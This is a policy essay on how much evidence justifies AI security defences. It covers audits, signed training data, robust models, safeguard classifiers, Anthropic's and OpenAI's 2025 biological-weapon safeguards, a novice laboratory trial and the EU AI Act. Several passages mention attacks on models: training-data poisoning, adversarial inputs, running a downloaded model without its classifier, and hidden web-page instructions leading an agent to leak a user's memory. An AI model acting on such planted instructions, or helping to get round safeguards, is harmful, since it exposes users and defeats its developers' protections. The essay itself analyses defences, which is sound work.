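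### Cheaper measures that do not change the model

Raff and colleagues recommend several measures that avoid the cost of a robust model. Some of them are useful even if nobody attacks.

| Measure | Use against an attack | Use without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digitally sign each training example and its label | Reveals later tampering, so the company can return to a clean version | Reveals accidental corruption |
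| Have several people label each example | Limits the influence of one dishonest worker | Improves the labels |
| Require a payment card or access key | Makes an attack slower and riskier | Little, and honest users lose time |
| Retrain the model regularly | Attacks built on the old version may stop working | Keeps the model up to date |
| Audit a random sample of predictions | Limits how high the attack rate can be | Measures ordinary errors |

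The case for audits is strongest, and Raff and colleagues recommend them whether or not a company worries about attacks. Signing data is cheap because the tools already exist. Extra labellers and frequent retraining cost more, but a company may want both to improve accuracy.

Limits on access can raise false alarms too. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation service customer who seems to live in France but requests translations between many pairs of languages, none including French. The customer might be copying the model or running a translation agency. A false alarm does little harm if the service only takes a closer look, but if it blocks the account automatically, it may lose a good customer.

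Ordinary security can also make an elaborate attack unworkable. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack on a model that detects hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. Even with only partial knowledge of the log, the attacker would need to know roughly 24,700 entries from a week of record access. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know roughly 140. To get the rest, the attacker would probably need help from the hospital's IT staff, and with that help he could bypass the model.

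The main objection to these measures is that they are not enough when the attacker has a copy of the model. He can then test millions of changes on his own computer, where no account rules or query limits apply, and send only the version that works. An audit might find the attack afterwards but would not stop it. Retraining helps only if he doesn't get the new version, but an antivirus company delivers each new version to every customer. Google could keep Gmail's model private because Gmail runs on Google's servers, but a company whose product runs on customers' computers cannot.

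Raff and colleagues accept the objection and recommend robust models for products that attackers can take apart. They add that a defence designed for one specific problem can be stronger than general robust training and have less overhead, citing earlier work on images and malware that Raff co-wrote. The same limit is more severe for safeguard classifiers, because someone who has downloaded a language model can run it without the classifier.

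### How much evidence each defence needs

Audits and signed training data are justified even without evidence of an attack, because they also help find ordinary errors. A convincing demonstration of the attack is enough to justify a measure like Gmail's secret scrambling, which barely affects users and which Google could switch off. It is also enough to justify a small network for intrusion detection if the company can tolerate a few more errors.

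The company needs much stronger evidence to justify robust training that lowers accuracy by several points. It should have grounds to believe that attacks exceed the break-even rate, or that capable attackers have a copy of the model and a reason to use it. It can go back to the ordinary model later, but it can't recover the training costs or undo 5 million wrong payment decisions.

The evidence needed to justify a safeguard classifier depends on how much it blocks. A narrow classifier that adds less than 1% to computing costs and refuses one request in 2,000 is reasonable once tests suggest that the model could give dangerous help. Blocking almost all of biology requires better evidence, both that the possible harm is severe and that a narrower block would not prevent it. Anthropic relaxed its block within about two months, so even a broad block can be temporary, although a scientist who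 needed the model in June would still have been delayed.

A defence is only reversible in practice if somebody is prepared to remove it, and Herley's argument about passwords suggests that people rarely do so unprompted. The company should therefore decide in advance what result would make it loosen or drop the defence. For example, it could loosen a payment filter if reviewers find fewer than one real attack in every 100 alarms.

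## How developers and lawmakers have set the burden of evidence

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with new safeguards against biological weapons because they could no longer rule out that the model could help someone build one. Neither company claimed to know that its model could do this, and neither pointed to anyone who had built such a weapon with a chatbot's help.

### Two precautions in 2025

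Anthropic did this first, in May, with Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules, bases a model's protections on its capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For these models, Anthropic runs safeguard classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, and protects the model's parameters against theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make theft harder because the parameters form a very large file.

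Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers said it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. But at release, Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and had not established that it needed the new protections.

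Anthropic said it acted anyway because it wanted the protections to be ready before a model certainly needed them, and because it expected to need practice in running them. Under its policy, the stricter level also applies when Anthropic has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

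OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. It classified the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could give such help.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It was OpenAI's best model at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert. The testing organisation SecureBio gave it ten questions requiring a thorough literature search, and it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried the agent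 thought that an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it, since a developer who did so might never see a large enough improvement. But the argument doesn't show where the threshold lies, and it could have justified the safeguards one model earlier or later. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card used almost the same wording to classify the company's next major model.

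In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the early classification. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that the agent's test results were similar to o3's, and that OpenAI's claim of safety depended on its safeguards for the first time. The classification therefore meant that OpenAI had to show that its filters would stop an attacker, whereas a developer with a weak model only has to show that the model can't help one.

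### A trial with 153 novices

Both companies had relied mainly on written tests and expert opinion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped lab in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

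Participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus that scientists use in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
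|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| The researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI access did not noticeably raise the number of people who finished, but it did seem to help people get further. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew its cells about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

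The models were weakest at helping with DNA assembly, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos are better than text at showing how to handle cells.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The formula for an empty attack record also applies to this result. A developer who thought before the trial that there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds should lower that estimate to about 22%. If the 30% estimate was for tripled odds, it should fall to about 10%.

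### What the trial says about the precaution

Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use, so the trial bears directly on Anthropic's decision. It suggests that Opus 4 could probably give a novice only modest help. The trial is less informative about ChatGPT agent, which was not on the list of models.

The trial's result does not show that the precaution was a mistake. Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial ended in August, so its decision should be judged by whether the evidence available then justified the burden. Even the later evidence does not rule out a substantial effect. Anthropic also wanted to practise applying the precaution, and that reason did not depend on whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

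Participants in the trial did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which would make an attack harder. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, learn to use the models better and connect them to other tools. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and they expect both models and users to improve.

The models have improved since, and Anthropic's assessments have become less reassuring. Under its current policy, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and "CB-2" capabilities if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, treats the models as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It calls the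 CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic has not settled the question about novices either. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, and it treats Opus 5 as having them as a precaution. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons.

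These cards support Anthropic's argument for practising early, because the company had run its classifiers for a year before it released models it was more worried about. The trial doesn't show that the decision of May 2025 was wrong, but the cards don't show that it was right either, because a dangerous model in 2026 would not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous.

### Fixing the standard in advance

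Both companies used thresholds, rules of the form "if a test shows capability X, we will add safeguard Y". For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through growing a virus, it will release the model only with a classifier that blocks such guidance. The developer writes the rule before knowing how the next model will perform, so neither side can demand stronger or weaker evidence after seeing the result.

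A capability threshold also relies on a question that testing can answer. Testing whether a model knows how to rescue a failed virology experiment takes days or weeks, while waiting for the frequency of biological attacks to become clear could take thousands of years. The test can't show whether anyone will attempt an attack, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge in advance that the capability alone is dangerous enough to justify acting.

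The method depends on the quality of the tests, which the developer usually runs. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house. It may also skip trials with human participants for models that do not advance the state of the art, because such trials are unlikely to change the assessment. Skipping them saves effort where safeguards are already in place, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence. Outside reviewers depend on what the company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, for instance, independently assesses the public evidence for a later Anthropic decision.

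Independent trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eight months after their first session, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model while the trial was running. A company that waited for such a trial before every release would fall far behind its competitors. Written tests are quick enough to run before each release, but the trial suggests they may overstate how much a model helps a novice do laboratory work.

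Tests also stop being informative once models do well on most of them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's choice of ASL-3 for that model but thought the process behind it was breaking down and might not lead to the right level for Opus 5.

A developer can also change the rule. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The earlier wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing anyone would seem to fit the old wording better than the new one. The new wording appeared with Claude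 Opus 4.8 in late May, less than two weeks before Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to reach that judgment, or that the old wording would have led to a different one, but it illustrates why outsiders would trust a threshold more if the developer could not reword it alone.

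Competition also puts pressure on the rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on strict thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

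One argument for such exceptions is that the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues. But the exceptions make the standard of evidence depend on what competitors do, although thresholds were meant to settle it beforehand. These plans are also voluntary, as the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out, while a law could bind all developers at once.

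### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two articles that deal directly with preventive security. Neither makes a documented attack a condition.

Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether a person should get a loan. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential information. Another article requires providers to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. A company that supplies a credit model to a bank therefore can't ignore poisoning just because nobody has poisoned such a model.

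The Act requires a supplier's security measures only to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the supplier doesn't have to adopt every defence. A supplier could argue that signing its training data is appropriate but that using a robust model is not, because the model would wrongly refuse more honest borrowers. The Act doesn't specify how much evidence would settle the question. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details.

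Article 15 also does not cover many systems that attackers are known to have targeted. Spam filters and malware detectors are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list expressly excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, and it leaves out face checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The legal duty depends on the harm a faulty system could do to people's safety and rights, not on whether attacks have been documented.

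Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. The definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so developers must consider the danger of a biological attack before one happens.

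Technical standards were late, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties through amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, for new models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaches of Article 55 | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
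| Article 55, for models on sale before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Article 15, for listed uses such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in products under EU safety rules | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

As of October 2026, the largest developers have legal duties to prevent attacks, but the supplier of a credit model has more than a year before its duties take effect.

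### Three ways to allocate the burden

The companies' thresholds and the AI Act both place much of the burden of evidence on whoever builds the system. This is one of three possible rules, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a bank is considering two defences for its loan model, and nobody has recorded an attack on such a model. Signing the training data would cost $20,000. Training a robust model would cost $10 million, and that model would also turn away some good borrowers. Each defence is meant for a different kind of attack, which would otherwise do $2 million of damage before the bank could respond.

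Under the first rule, whoever proposes a defence has to show that it is needed. This protects the bank from spending $10 million on a threat that may never appear. But it also blocks the signatures, since their supporters can't point to a poisoned loan model either. Gathering evidence about poisoning could easily cost more than the $20,000 needed for the signatures. The rule is also harder for outsiders, such as regulators or researchers, to satisfy, because the bank holds the records that would show whether anyone has tried to poison a model.

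The second rule puts the burden on whoever deploys the system, so the bank would have to show that its model is safe without a given defence. This makes sense in that the bank can audit its own loan applications and outsiders can't. The rule also gives a sensible result for the signatures, which the bank would buy. But the bank could never prove that no one will manipulate an application, so a strict version would force it to buy the robust model too, along with every other defence that anybody suggested. Herley's argument about passwords applies fully to this rule.

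Under the third rule, the required evidence varies with how severe and reversible the harm is and what the defence costs. The condition for building a defence now instead of waiting, *qL₁ > (1 − q)C*, can be rearranged to show how likely the attack has to be:

*q > C / (C + L₁)*

Here *C* is the price of the defence and *L₁* is the damage before the bank can respond. The formula assumes that the defence works. For the signatures, the required probability is about 1%, which a convincing demonstration might be enough to justify. For the robust model it is about 83%, and the bank could hardly justify an estimate that high without signs of actual attacks.

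| Who carries the burden | Signed training data | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever proposes the defence | Bank does nothing | Bank does nothing |
| Whoever deploys the system | Bank buys it | Bank buys it |
| Varies with harm and cost | Bank buys it if an attack is at least 1% likely | Bank buys it if an attack is at least 83% likely |

Reversibility affects both *C* and *L₁*. *C* is smaller if the bank can recover part of the cost by cancelling a defence, while irreparable damage from the first attack makes *L₁* larger and lowers the standard of evidence. For a mass-casualty attack, the required probability is too small to measure, so developers use evidence about capabilities instead.

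The third rule gives the most sensible results here, but it is the easiest to manipulate because it depends on the estimate of *L₁*. A supplier of robust models would estimate the damage as high, while a bank that didn't want to pay would estimate it as low. Agreeing on an estimate and recording it before anyone proposes a particular defence would limit this, as a threshold does.

In practice the second and third rules can work together. The AI Act requires the provider to show that its system complies, but requires only measures that fit the risk. Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that a model is far below the threshold and, if there is doubt, to apply a specific set of safeguards rather than every imaginable one. Both place the burden of evidence on whoever can gather it most easily, without demanding proof of perfect safety.

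### Duties that produce evidence

All of these rules work better with more information, and some laws now require companies to supply it. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason for rules that produce it, and they list fifteen goals for such rules. Nine are duties to document aspects of the most advanced systems, such as their intended uses, risks, security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. The rest include government AI institutes, whistleblower protections and incident reports. Courts could also compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

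By one count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of fifteen policy goals and partly adopted five more. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions in the comparison fully required independent risk assessments, so developers' own tests usually remained the main evidence. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

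Casper and colleagues add that companies have an incentive not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice that warns engineers against mentioning a possible design fault in an email, since an opposing lawyer could use it in court. A voluntary system would therefore tend to miss the most useful documents. A legal duty to keep records weakens that incentive, because a company without records would already be breaking the law.

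Critics might object that such duties are a burden and a first step towards stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of what the duties require, and that the evidence is meant to inform lawmakers, even if it persuades them to go further. The first reply is stronger for OpenAI than for a small firm with a specialised model, which may have made no such promises and have no staff to write the reports.

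Bommasani and colleagues also recommend reporting harmful events that occur after a model's release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Without that protection, a researcher who finds a way around a safeguard could be sued or lose access for breaking the terms of service. Legal protection would lead to more demonstrations, which are already plentiful, but it would also let outsiders check whether a company's defences work.

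Incident reports are more useful for estimating how often attacks happen, but only if they include failed attacks. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If a bank detected 500 manipulated loan applications and rejected all of them, it would probably have nothing to report. But another bank would need that number for a break-even calculation. Reports would be far more informative if they had to include the number of detected attempts and the number of inputs checked.

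For biological misuse, even complete reports of attempts would not settle the central question, because a refused request rarely shows whether the user was a terrorist or a student. Regular trials like the one by Hong and colleagues would help more. Researchers could repeat the same tasks with newer models and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate, and publish the results whether or not AI helped.

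### Dates for reconsidering a defence

Better evidence matters only if someone uses it to change a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both left room for this in 2025, but neither set a deadline. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT agent's memory at launch, in case hidden instructions on a web page made it reveal what it remembered about a user, and said it might revisit the decision. Users lost only a convenient feature, which OpenAI could restore at any time. Without a review date, however, the restriction could have stayed in place simply because nobody reconsidered it.

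At its review date, a defence may lapse unless its supporters make the case for it again, or continue unless its critics make the case against it. Lapsing by default suits a costly defence against a frequent attack. If the bank bought the robust model, it could plan to return to the ordinary one after two years unless audits found enough manipulated applications. The audits would have to include attempts that the robust model stopped.

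Letting a safeguard against a rare catastrophe lapse automatically would be dangerous. Two years without a biological attack would be almost no evidence about the threat, and the safeguard's supporters would have no new attacks to cite even if they were right. The safeguard should continue by default, but the developer should have to report on things that can change within two years, such as how much the model helps novices in trials and how many harmless questions the classifier blocks. If the trials showed that the model helped novices little, the developer could narrow or remove the classifier.

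The thresholds also need review. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing a measure altogether, not just adjusting its value. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for instance, measures the computing used to train a model, so a dangerous model could fall below it if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. A scheduled review with outside evaluators would let lawmakers correct the thresholds in public and would make it harder for a company to loosen its own standard just before a release.
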